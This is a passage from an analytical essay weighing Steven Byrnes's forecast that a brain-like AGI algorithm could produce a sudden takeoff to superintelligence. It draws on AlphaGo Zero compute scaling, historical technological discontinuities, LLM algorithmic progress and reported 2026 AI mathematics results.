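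His 2021 guess of three to six years, from rough research code to polished and widely used tools, starts when somebody has a first version of the algorithm running, whereas the two years start when the results impress people. A project could therefore go unnoticed for several years and still fit both estimates.

### Byrnes's reasons

A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, without the head start that LLMs get from imitation. But Byrnes thinks nothing in particular would stop it at human level. Any obstacle to superintelligence he can think of would already have kept the system from using language or doing useful intellectual work.

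He also expects a large category of research, adapting AI to each new job, to disappear. In the comments, he imagines developers who want an LLM to run a restaurant. They might collect emails and files from successful restaurants, or build a simulated one for the model to practise in. Human restaurateurs do neither. Likewise, a person controlling an unfamiliar robot gets better within hours. If brain-like AGI learned like that, nobody would have to adapt it this way. A commenter replied that this would make little difference to takeoff speed if LLMs can soon do the adapting themselves, quickly and cheaply.

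Engineers could also improve on the human brain by adding neurons, running the system faster, making it more interested in ideas than in status, and letting copies share what they learn. Finally, Byrnes thinks that once people understood the algorithm in outline, they could look up the brain's remaining tricks in the some 100,000 papers on its details whenever they got stuck. This seems optimistic, because neuroscientists wrote those papers without knowing which details mattered to the algorithm, and many probably recorded the wrong things.

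Byrnes challenges anyone who expects a gradual takeoff to name a bottleneck that would let a system do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work. His critics have suggested that early versions could be inefficient or that many separate innovations could be needed.

### What happened in chess and Go

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the AlphaZero comparison using its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which also learned Go without human games. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best, with less than a threefold increase in total computation.

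In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), Greenblatt expresses such gains in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how spread out a group is. On a bell curve, about one person in six is more than 1 SD above average, and about one in 740 is more than 3 SDs above. The training curve suggests that ten times the computation adds about 4 SDs. He lowers this estimate to between 2 and 4, partly because a larger version of the program seems to have needed more computation to reach the same ratings.

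Greenblatt puts a skilled player 2 SDs above the median player and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 SDs above it, a gap of 5.5. If every tenfold increase in computation adds *r* SDs, then

extra computation needed = 10^(5.5 ÷ *r*)

| Evidence for the rate | SDs per tenfold increase | Extra computation for 5.5 SDs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs' results on exams and programming contests | about 1 | about 300,000 times |
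| AlphaGo Zero, cautious reading | 2 | about 560 times |
| AlphaGo Zero, generous reading | 4 | about 24 times |
| Brain size and IQ in people | up to 6 | about 8 times |

Greenblatt's own range for Go is 30 to 300 times. The last row is based on the finding that a brain 12 per cent (1 SD) larger than average goes with an IQ about 0.3 SDs higher. A tenfold increase is about 20 such steps, which gives 6 SDs. He gives this less weight than the evidence from AI, because he expects automated AI research to roughly continue AI's trend so far. He also notes that larger brains may be healthier, in which case 6 SDs would be too high.

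How quickly a company could scale up training 300 times depends on the starting price. If an impressive brain-like system cost $670,000 to train, which is the price of one human lifetime of computation by Carlsmith's central estimate, then 30 to 300 times as much computation would cost $20 million to $200 million. A rich company could spend that almost immediately. If the first impressive version cost $67 billion, nobody could pay for 30 times as much, and progress would have to wait for better chips or algorithms. Claim 5 therefore depends heavily on claim 3, that brain-like AGI needs only modest computing power.

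Progress looks much slower when measured over the whole history of the field. Chess programs took about 49 years to get from human beginner to superhuman, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Go programs took more than 30 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

But those decades include the time people spent finding the right method and waiting for fast enough computers. Byrnes starts counting only once the method works. DeepMind's first Go program beat the European champion in October 2015, and a successor beat the world's top-ranked player 19 months later, in May 2017, which is within his limit of two years.

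AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* argues from the longer histories that if AI crosses the human range slowly and at different times in single skills, a general system that combines many of them probably won't cross it much faster. It allows that general AI might differ, for instance if faster hardware drove most of the progress in board games and better algorithms drive it elsewhere.

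Byrnes suggested a looser analogy between today's LLMs and the Go programs before AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that those programs already played quite well. If the analogy holds, LLMs would automate a large part of human work before the new method arrived, and the new method would then need a year or two and vast computing resources to surpass the best people. Takeoff would still be fast, but it would not come from a small group or surprise a world that LLMs had left unchanged.

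Games are also unusually easy to learn from. In Go, the winner is always clear, and a program can lose millions of games with almost no consequences. One commenter thought this made AlphaZero a poor guide to fields where failed experiments are expensive. The objection suggests that a brain-like system would take longer than AlphaZero to find out which of its ideas were right. It doesn't show that progress would stop at human level, since scientists have repeatedly gone beyond existing knowledge without a perfect scoring system.

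### Weaker versions first

The best-known argument against a sudden last step is "Takeoff speeds", a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano. He expects AI to transform the world quickly but in visible stages. In his scenario, world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasons that people usually build a mediocre version of a technology before an excellent one, and that even a mediocre AI would be very valuable.

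Christiano would also expect a machine's advantages over people to arrive early. Developers could use extra speed, size or copies to make up for an AI's other weaknesses, so by the time it matched people overall, it would already have used much of the gain available from those advantages. Byrnes replies that this can't be true of every advantage. Something has to come last and limit the rest, which is his point about the missing bottleneck.

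The essay also argues that chimpanzees' failure at science is weak evidence about how hard it is to develop partial scientific ability, because evolution didn't select them for it. Engineers would aim for useful abilities from the start and could expect partial success. This weakens one of Byrnes's arguments, although evolution didn't select people for doing physics either.

Greenblatt applied Christiano's reasoning to brain-like AI and suggested that computational efficiency could be a bottleneck. The first version might need 1,000 times a human lifetime's computation to match top experts, while already beating people at some specific tasks. Developers would run it on the huge clusters they had built for LLMs. They might then need a long time to make it as efficient as the brain, which would give the world warning. He noted that a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern LLM, yet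 building today's models took many years of research.

Byrnes expects developers to do most of the work on efficiency early, while the method still looks irrelevant. Whether he is right probably depends on who controls the project. A large AI company could run an unproven method on a big cluster, while a small laboratory would have to make it cheap first, as Sapient did when it trained a language version of HRM for about $1,472.

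They also disagree about combining the new method with LLMs. Greenblatt thinks a brain-like learner would do better with a huge amount of imitation added, even though people manage without it, and that this would make its progress smoother. Byrnes answers by imagining that Alice has a module in her brain that makes her repeat what she heard Bob say whenever the same situation comes up. He thinks the module would make it harder for her to understand Bob, who may be wrong or may have said something she didn't follow.

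That is a good argument against copying as a way of learning, but developers could combine the two in other ways, such as using an LLM to teach the new system, check its work or serve as its reference library. Greenblatt also replied that progress will be more gradual if data from people helps a system through the human range, whether by imitation or by prediction.

In a later comment, Greenblatt gave about a 3 per cent chance to an extreme version of the forecast, in which a team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 H100 chips goes from unimpressive to superintelligent AI in under two weeks, before any better-funded group builds powerful AI. He gave about a 10 per cent chance to a sudden algorithmic jump, worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress, happening before AI can fully automate AI research. He also thought the huge investment in AI roughly doubled the odds of gradual takeoff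 relative to sudden takeoff, because only the gradual view had predicted that investment.

If LLMs automate AI research first, the number of person-years will matter less. Greenblatt guesses that a leading company could then run 20,000 AI researchers at 50 times human speed, equivalent to a million people. They could do 30,000 person-years of thinking in 11 days, though they would still have to wait for experiments. The calendar estimate might then hold even if Byrnes's research estimate were too low by a factor of 1,000.

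### One insight or twenty

Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* proposed the second bottleneck, that the brain might rely on something like 20 innovations, each hard to find and each making an AI somewhat smarter. The commenter made up the number 20, but the genome has ample room for that many. A few of them might produce an AI that was impressive but very expensive to run, or about as capable as an unskilled worker, and finding the rest could take years.

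The commenter's argument for this is that evolution improves a design through small changes, each of which has to help the animal. Each part of the brain's algorithm was therefore probably useful before the later parts existed, so an engineer who found only some of the parts should also get something useful. The commenter conceded that one innovation might still provide most of the benefit.

Somebody else replied with the example of a steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copied a modern engine piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. Researchers who copy the cortex are also copying a finished design, and they needn't find its parts in the order that evolution did. The same person suggested that rats may already have all the essential parts. If so, a larger brain still had to evolve ways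 to feed itself and protect itself from cancer, whereas an engineer could change one number and buy more chips. A program that thought like a rat would look unimpressive beside an LLM, even though its makers might be very close to something much better.

Byrnes's own answer again relies on the threshold. He argues that a system missing important parts wouldn't do anything that LLMs can't, so most of the innovations would come before anyone was impressed. The commenter didn't see why there should be a lot of work before the threshold but little after it.

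A rough calculation supports the commenter. Suppose the system is equally likely to become impressive after any of the 20 innovations. On average, nine or ten would remain, and researchers would have to find each in about three person-years to stay within Byrnes's limit. He can fairly object that the chances aren't equal, because LLMs have set such a high standard for what counts as impressive. But then the forecast depends more on the order in which two technologies mature and less on the simplicity of the cortex.

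*General Evolvable Brains*, from Overcoming Bias, the blog of Yudkowsky's 2008 debate opponent Robin Hanson, raises the more extreme possibility that general intelligence comes mainly from a very large set of mental tools and simple ways of searching for useful combinations of them. In that case, someone who discovered the search method would still have to supply the tools. That would take only training if the cortex learns its tools within a lifetime, but it might take decades of engineering if evolution provided them.

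### Jumps in older technologies

Both sides appeal to how technology usually develops. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for cases where a technology suddenly jumped ahead of its earlier trend. It collected data on 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, explosives and chess programs, and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record stood at 600 units and had been rising by two a year, a new record of 800 five years later would be 190 units above the trend, a 95-year jump. The investigation called a jump of at least 100 years "large", and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

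| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| Large | 39 | 15 |
| Robust | 20 | 16 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 large and robust jumps. They include the first atomic bombs, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the Pyramid of Djoser. The 12 trends are 32 per cent of the total, but this is more of an upper limit than an estimate for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they expected to contain jumps.

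Neither of the two AI trends jumped ahead by even ten years' worth of progress. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. The Toronto network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest was only a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend was very short. The network is therefore a weaker precedent for Byrnes's argument than its reputation suggests.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives improved over about a thousand years from roughly half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. That is the clearest case of new scientific understanding producing a sudden leap, but it took a project costing around $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

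The history of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, is closer to Byrnes's scenario. Physicists understood the standard theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found superconduction at around that limit in an unexpected class of ceramics. By 1987 the record was over 90 kelvin, and by 1988 it was about 125. A neglected approach overtook the leading one within two years and without a giant project. But the later gains came after the first discovery was public and other laboratories could join in.

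The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, brought a sudden jump in crossing speed after years of gradual progress. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but this didn't affect the record time for crossing the ocean until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles. By then aircraft were about four times as fast as the best liners. Brain-like AI might similarly improve for years on toy problems and in robots before it did anything better than an LLM. Someone who had followed the range of aircraft could have predicted the jump, so people who knew which obscure measurements to watch might get some warning of brain-like AI.

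Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a lasting change in the speed of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in speed, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. So a first surprising result from a brain-like system would be a reason to expect more soon. But measures of one feature of a product, such as a ship's size, jumped much more often than measures of overall performance. General intelligence is closer to overall performance, so jumps in it are probably rarer.

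### What LLMs needed after the Transformer

The history of LLMs is more direct evidence of how much a learning algorithm needs to improve after its discovery. Researchers have estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train AI by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. If new algorithms typically leave that much room for improvement, brain-like AGI would still need a lot of work after its first success.

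In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations from that period by removing them from small models. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other studies that the rest added less than another tenfold.

Byrnes (2026) explains much of the difference in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The advantage of Transformers over the older LSTM networks grows with the amount of computation. If that advantage were ten times greater at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, the usual method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, even if nobody had changed the algorithm. Apart from the Transformer itself, Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have multiplied efficiency by less than about ten.

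He checked this against nanochat, a small program that costs $73 to train and matches OpenAI's GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 in 2019. His rough division of the 600-fold saving is:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Programs that make better use of the chips | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

The factors multiply to 600 because Byrnes chose them to fit, so the table shows only that his account is possible.

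Byrnes takes the history as modest support for one side of an older debate, which holds that people with the right method quickly get close to the best results their data and hardware allow. The other side expects a long tail of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find. Oddly, Christiano belongs to the first camp. In 2018 he thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, data and software tools of 2017, could nearly reach the 2017 state of the art in major areas of machine learning within three years. That is 60 person-years, only twice Byrnes's upper limit.

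The two can agree about this and still expect different takeoffs. If ideas come quickly once the hardware exists, then the pace of progress depends on hardware, which improves fairly smoothly. Byrnes thinks the hardware for the cortical algorithm already exists, so all the progress would come at once when someone finds the missing idea.

Byrnes first estimated three to five, then raised this to about ten after commenters pushed back. One commenter listed many techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, and credited a single new method of adjusting weights with doubling efficiency. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that between 2023 and 2025 the computation needed to match an earlier model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. But that estimate includes training after the initial imitation stage, and Epoch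 AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that what people call algorithmic progress also includes better data. Developers catching up with a leading model can also train on its outputs, an advantage the first brain-like system wouldn't have.

Byrnes's analysis is more convincing about the learning algorithm than about everything built around it. The Transformer of 2018 was far less capable than today's LLMs, even if its core was already fairly efficient. Developers had to add far more computation, carefully chosen data, and training by trial and error. Byrnes argues that brain-like AGI wouldn't depend on curated data and would need so little computation that researchers could run experiments quickly. If either assumption is wrong, the history of LLMs is evidence that the last step would take a long time.

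A small team would also have more trouble finding improvements that depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that many past improvements to LLMs helped more as computation increased. Until 2022, developers trained LLMs with the wrong balance of model size and training data, partly because finding the mistake took a series of very large training runs. If the cortical algorithm has similar settings, experiments on ten chips might not reveal the right values.

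## What current AI systems show about the forecast

The amount of research left after someone discovers a cortical algorithm matters less if LLMs reach superintelligence first. Claim 6 is that they won't. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicted that LLMs "will never be able to carry out those kinds of projects", such as building a billion-dollar company without human help. He didn't think training on images and video, practice on tasks with automatically checked answers, or better software around the model would change this.

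Eighteen months later, nobody has reported an LLM doing anything of the kind. Byrnes predicted this, but it is weak evidence because hardly any people have built a company that size from nothing in 18 months either. Waiting longer could refute a prediction that something will never happen, but couldn't confirm it. The smaller abilities such a project would need are more informative. LLMs can already write a business plan and much of a young company's software, but people still choose the goals and step in when a long project goes wrong.

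### What Byrnes changed his mind about

In February 2026, Byrnes discussed this progress with the podcaster Liron Shapira in *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*. Shapira, a software engineer, said he hardly looked at his own code any more. He paid $200 a month for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and thought it was worth $20,000, about the cost of an engineer. Byrnes hadn't installed a programming agent, but he believed the reports. He said he had never had a firm view of how far LLMs would get by then, but supposed he would have guessed too low.

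He also stopped saying that LLMs would "plateau", pointing out that chess programs keep getting better at chess. He now claims that LLMs will never match the human brain in certain respects, however much they improve in others.

The new wording is more accurate but harder to refute unless he names those respects in advance. He named a few. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing a complicated programming language and kept it off the internet, Claude Code would be worse at using it than he was. Anyone willing to spend a year on it could test this. He also said that an LLM given a joystick, an oddly shaped robot and a month to practise would control the robot badly, and that LLMs are much better at imitating what people do in minutes, or maybe hours, than what people do in weeks or months.

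### Why an imitator might never learn for itself

All three predictions rest on one argument. The weights of an LLM normally stay fixed during use, so anything it learns then has to go into its context window, the text it takes as input. Byrnes thinks a context window can hold information but can't replace the understanding stored in weights.

Byrnes imagines training an LLM on text with all traces of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed, and then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Almost every sentence in those books depends on other concepts that were missing from the training text. A student would need weeks to learn the material, and her brain would change as she studied. The LLM's weights would stay the same, and it would have a fixed number of layers in which to build one idea on another before producing the next word. Byrnes predicts that it would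 fail on any difficult question the textbooks don't answer directly, but nobody has run the experiment.

Byrnes doesn't think an LLM could gain the ability to keep improving by being trained to imitate a learner. Suppose a network is trained to predict each move a program makes as it learns an Atari game from scratch over a million moves. The network could probably copy the program's play at any stage in the recording, but Byrnes doesn't think it would go on improving after the recording ended. The program improved because its weights changed again and again, and a network with frozen weights would have to reproduce all those changes in its activations. A perfect imitator with unlimited computing power could do this by searching over every possible program, including the one it was imitating, but real networks can't.

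One objection is that an LLM could write itself a helpful explanation of matrices, then read it to understand eigenvectors, so the number of layers wouldn't limit the whole chain of reasoning. Byrnes replies that such an explanation is just another page of the textbook. This seems too quick, because an explanation written for a particular reader can be much easier to follow than a textbook. The experiment would settle the question better than either argument.

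Developers could also update an LLM's weights by training it repeatedly on its own conclusions, but Byrnes expects that it would absorb its mistakes, build on them and gradually get worse. That is less of a problem where a computer can check the conclusions, as in programming and much of mathematics. He accepts that somebody might attach a real learning procedure to an LLM, but says that procedure, rather than imitation, would then be doing the learning. His argument is therefore about the limits of imitation alone, and does little to settle what AI companies could build.

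People in the industry disagree about how hard continual learning will be to achieve. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Dwarkesh Patel that its absence is a major obstacle. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought it might be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Progress so far has mostly been better note-taking. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes and memory files will be quite useful over 2026 and 2027, but also describes a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, that kept bringing up an irrelevant note about apples. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, July 2026) observes that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context, which is the approach Byrnes expects to fail.

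### How much of an LLM is imitation

Since about 2024, developers have trained LLMs much more by trial and error, on problems whose answers a program can check. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes this as a massive shift, after OpenAI scaled up next-word prediction a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. If trial and error now supplies most of an LLM's ability, an argument about LLMs learning by imitation matters less.

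By August 2026 Byrnes was arguing that LLMs get little of their ability from trial-and-error training compared with learning to predict text. When a model writes 10,000 tokens and is then graded only on whether its answer was right, it gets at most one bit of information. A model predicting 10,000 tokens of existing text gets a correction on every token. In an interview he also cited research which found that if an LLM could solve a problem after trial-and-error training, it could usually have solved it before that training within about a thousand attempts. Going from one success in 1,000 to nearly certain success takes about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Going from random weights to one success in 1,000 takes hundreds or thousands of bits.

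He has warned against relying too heavily on that research, which used small public models and is now old. It also doesn't establish a limit on what trial and error can add. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row and the untrained model gets each step right 10 per cent of the time, it will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. If practice raises each step to 95 per cent, it will succeed 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). The model has learned no new kind of step, so Byrnes would be right that its knowledge came from imitation, but it can now do a task that was out of reach. Running a company might be a very long series of such steps.

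### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, Byrnes's example of a problem that had remained unsolved despite a large prize, is that all the nontrivial zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on one line. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of its LLM, Claude, had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis. The attempt did raise the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent.

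Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the hypothesis itself "no closer to being solved". The mathematician James Maynard told TechSpot that there was "no pathway" from Claude's methods to the full result. The hypothesis had been proved by 20 November, 102 days after Anthropic's announcement.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude. He released it with a four-page note and no paper (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

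The proof helps Byrnes in one way, because anyone who had argued on 19 November that a reachable proof would already have been found would have been wrong, and the same argument about learning algorithms could be wrong too. But he had also imagined a sceptic who said that the hypothesis would be settled if companies spent billions on it, and had answered "maybe", but not necessarily. The sceptic now looks closer to the truth, since the proof came within months of a rich AI company making a serious attempt, and the search for better learning algorithms has had that kind of money for years.

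Someone following mathematics in 2026 could see AI results getting stronger month by month, though nobody could have predicted the date of the biggest one. In July, Claude Fable 5 settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old question about when polynomial formulas can be reversed, as Fortune (2026) reported. In September, OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American.

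Nobody can yet say whether Byrnes is right to guess that the proof need not be complicated. Five days after the release there was a version of 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, but that is still about 1,900 pages at 40 lines a page. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a guide for human readers, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still left thirteen steps to the computer-checked version. The first form of a discovery can therefore be far longer than necessary, which gives some support to people who think the cortical algorithm is simple.

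The result fits badly with Byrnes's description of LLMs as a research aid in the same class as Google or a programming library, since no library has ever proved a theorem like this. People did contribute. Alpöge, in an account quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Even so, Claude did a much larger share of the work than a search engine does for a mathematician.

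It fits better with his narrower claim, that LLMs do best where they have both plenty of human work to imitate and a way to check answers automatically, as they do in mathematics. He had said that the models behind earlier AI results weren't building new fields, because mathematicians could understand the results quickly with concepts they already had. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, complained to Fortune that current AI gives the "how" without the "why". Byrnes's claim will be in doubt if the readable version of the Riemann proof turns out to rest on a new theory that takes experts a year to learn, but not if it turns out to be an enormous and ingenious combination of known tools.

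### A new method that resembles the old one

Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) that even if LLMs run into a limit, the method that replaces them may not be very exotic. He treats the history of AI as a family tree and asks how recent a common ancestor AGI and LLMs will have. He expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning, because it is a reasonable way to run the brain's learning on a computer. That leaves the transformer, which dates only from 2017, as the part of LLMs that AGI is most likely to do without.

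For the wait until the next discovery of that size, he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *T* years will probably last about *T* more. A formula that gives his numbers is

chance of waiting longer than *t* years = *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*)

The wait then has a 25 per cent chance of being shorter than *T*/3. The first two rows below are his, and the third applies the same rule to an older ancestor.

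| Last discovery of the same size | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers and LLMs (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

The rule is crude, since each row depends on a single date, and its result depends on what the user assumes about the missing method. Alexander thinks the method is a close relative of LLMs and gets three to five years. Byrnes thinks it is a very different learning algorithm, perhaps one that doesn't use backpropagation at all, so the third row might be the right one for him.

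Alexander also concludes that progress would resume wherever LLMs stopped, at about the same rate. In his account, AI companies would notice that scaling no longer worked, spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had, and carry on. Greenblatt's suggestion that developers would combine a new method with LLMs is consistent with this view.

But Alexander also notes that companies were mostly scaling up during the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, and that they wouldn't have to do this again because they already own the chips. That sounds more like a jump in progress than a continuation of the current trend. If the new method could learn with one human lifetime's worth of computation, a company with a thousand times that much would have no reason to go at the old pace. Alexander says that the big companies won't risk pursuing new methods while LLMs keep improving.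 If he is right, the people working on alternatives in the meantime will mostly be in small groups, where Byrnes expects the discovery to happen.

### Who would find the algorithm

LLMs, and not only a small group of people, might search for the next method. Alexander expects AI research to speed up further once AI can contribute to it. Byrnes expects LLMs to help people find the next method, but not to find it on their own. In a thought experiment from the interview that suggests why, millions of LLMs are sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. People in a similar position invented language, science and a global economy, but Byrnes doubts that the LLMs would keep building new knowledge on old in that way.

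He allowed, though, that LLMs might invent a single new mathematical concept out of existing knowledge. He doubts that they could hold the concept in a context window, play with it for months and build on it. This weakens his case against them if the cortical algorithm is as simple as claim 1 says, because the algorithm may then be only an idea or two away from published work, and LLMs might manage a discovery of that size. If it takes a long chain of new ideas, his doubts about LLMs apply, but a small group of people would also find it harder.

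Byrnes also warns against inferring too much from how well LLMs program. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised data and practice tasks, and they have worked especially hard on programming, so LLMs' other abilities may lag behind. But programming is a large part of any search for a learning algorithm, because researchers have to write the code for each candidate before they can run it.

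The Riemann proof is an uncertain guide to how well LLMs would search for the cortical learning algorithm. Lean can confirm each small step of a proof, which gives a model feedback on partial progress. Researchers can also test a candidate cortical algorithm by running it to see whether it learns. But if the algorithm does nothing useful until all its parts are in place, a candidate with nine parts out of ten would score about as badly as a nonsensical one.

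On the other hand, the tests would take little computing if Byrnes is right. His estimate of 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the first months of a mouse's life comes to less than two hours on one RTX 4090 gaming card. A company with 1,000 such cards could test about 14,000 candidates a day at that scale, with LLMs proposing each new batch. Real candidates would be less efficient, and most would be bad ideas. Still, a lower computing requirement makes it easier for an automated search to find the algorithm before a small group of people does, so claim 3 makes the small group more able to succeed but also less likely to be first.

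### Three routes to superintelligence

If LLMs reach AGI before brain-like systems do, claim 6 is false. The change would probably be fast but easy to see coming, because companies would sell each model along the way, as they do now, and outsiders would test it. The last stage could still take only months if LLMs came to do most of the research. A superintelligence might or might not then build brain-like AGI.

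LLMs might instead discover the new algorithm, which would then overtake them. This would most likely happen inside a company that already had the best LLMs and many chips, so the move from first success to widespread use could be quicker than in Byrnes's scenario. The public would know that the company had very capable AI, but not that it had just switched to another kind. Safety tests designed for LLMs might reveal little about the new system. Before the discovery, who is going to make it affects who could notice and how many people would have to keep the secret. Byrnes has said he isn't sure he cares who makes it, which is reasonable for the period afterward.

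The most abrupt route is the original one, in which people find the algorithm separately. In the interview with Shapira, Byrnes compared LLMs to aeroplanes and the next method to a rocket. A new heat tile is progress towards a rocket, but people who care only about aeroplanes ignore it because it doesn't help them. Better LLMs increase this neglect by raising the standard an obscure method must reach before anyone notices it. They also make it less likely that the method will go long enough without competition. After 2026, it is less plausible that a group would work for years on a rival to LLMs without LLMs doing a large part of the work.

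## How soon the algorithm might be found

A small group working apart from the big AI companies has to find the algorithm before LLMs take over most of the research. Byrnes thinks superintelligent brain-like AGI is "probably" 5 to 25 years away. He gave that range in June 2025, in *Foom & Doom 1*, and again in January 2026, when he revised *Two subsystems*. From the later date, that means 2031 to 2051. He gave no probabilities, and both times he said he might be wrong in either direction.

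Byrnes expects programming, debugging, scaling up and training to take "only a couple years" once somebody has a complete algorithm, which puts the discovery between about 2029 and 2049. In 2021 he guessed that getting from research code to polished tools would take longer, three to six years. If that older guess is right, somebody would have to find the algorithm by 2028 for superintelligence to arrive in 2031.

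### The learner and its drives

Byrnes divides the search by brain subsystem. He thinks researchers could plausibly work out the Learning Subsystem, mainly the cortex, within a decade or two, though it might take longer. Most of the uncertainty in his range comes from this part of the search.

People who think this is too soon often argue that the brain is extremely complicated and that neuroscientists are nowhere near understanding it. Byrnes agrees about the brain as a whole, and doesn't expect anybody to understand it fully until after superintelligence. But he argues that an engineer can ignore a lot of it. For example, an AGI doesn't need the genome's instructions for which muscles to contract when vomiting. This is a good reply for the Steering Subsystem but a weaker one for the cortex, because neuroscientists studying the cortex have been looking for what an engineer would need, and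 their theories still contradict each other.

The Steering Subsystem might take much less time to build, because it needs only the drives the system must have to become intelligent. Byrnes isn't sure what those are. His first candidate is curiosity, since a system that knows nothing has no other reason to explore. It may need this drive only early on, because later it would look for information whenever that helped with another goal. With curiosity alone, it might study the shapes of clouds for ever, so his second candidate is a drive to pay attention to people and their speech. Newborns seem to have this drive, which Byrnes places in the brainstem.

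Neither drive looks hard to program. Machine learning researchers have worked on curiosity for years, and existing software can already tell whether a sound is speech. Byrnes leaves out the social instincts because people can have very different instincts and still be intelligent. His example is high-functioning sociopaths, who can understand science and carry out elaborate plans.

His third candidate could take far longer. The Steering Subsystem may also send training signals, and settings such as learning rates, to particular parts of the developing cortex. Byrnes admits his account of this is vague. The Asterisk essayist thinks there could be hundreds or thousands of separate training signals, and if an AGI needs most of them, the drives might take as long to work out as the cortex. Byrnes says a competent researcher might get the drives right in a couple of tries, or the job might be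 "super hard".

The search for the algorithm and the search for the right drives complicate each other. A correct cortical algorithm with the wrong drives might learn nothing useful, and researchers couldn't easily tell it from a wrong algorithm. With 50 plausible algorithms and 50 plausible sets of drives, they would have 2,500 combinations to try. They can narrow this down a little by testing drives such as curiosity on existing learning programs, but a drive that suits today's networks may not suit the cortex's algorithm.

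### Why not sooner or later

Byrnes responds to people who think 2030 is too early by pointing out that LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. Part of that time was spent building data centres and training a large pool of experts, neither of which he thinks a brain-like system would need. He adds that deep learning was a minor field as recently as 2012.

Byrnes's two examples, LLMs and deep learning, are about how fast a field moves once it has the right method. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, before LLMs took off, so the rise of LLMs is weak evidence of how long a discovery takes. Deep learning fits his argument less well, because backpropagation was out of favour for about 25 years. But much of that delay came from waiting for faster chips, and Byrnes thinks the chips for a cortical algorithm already exist.

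Byrnes doubts that researchers will find the algorithm within five years, though some people expect them to. He says he bases this on where researchers are now and how fast they are moving. Outsiders can't check his judgment. He also hopes the search fails until there is a better plan for safety, so he has a reason not to publish what he thinks is missing.

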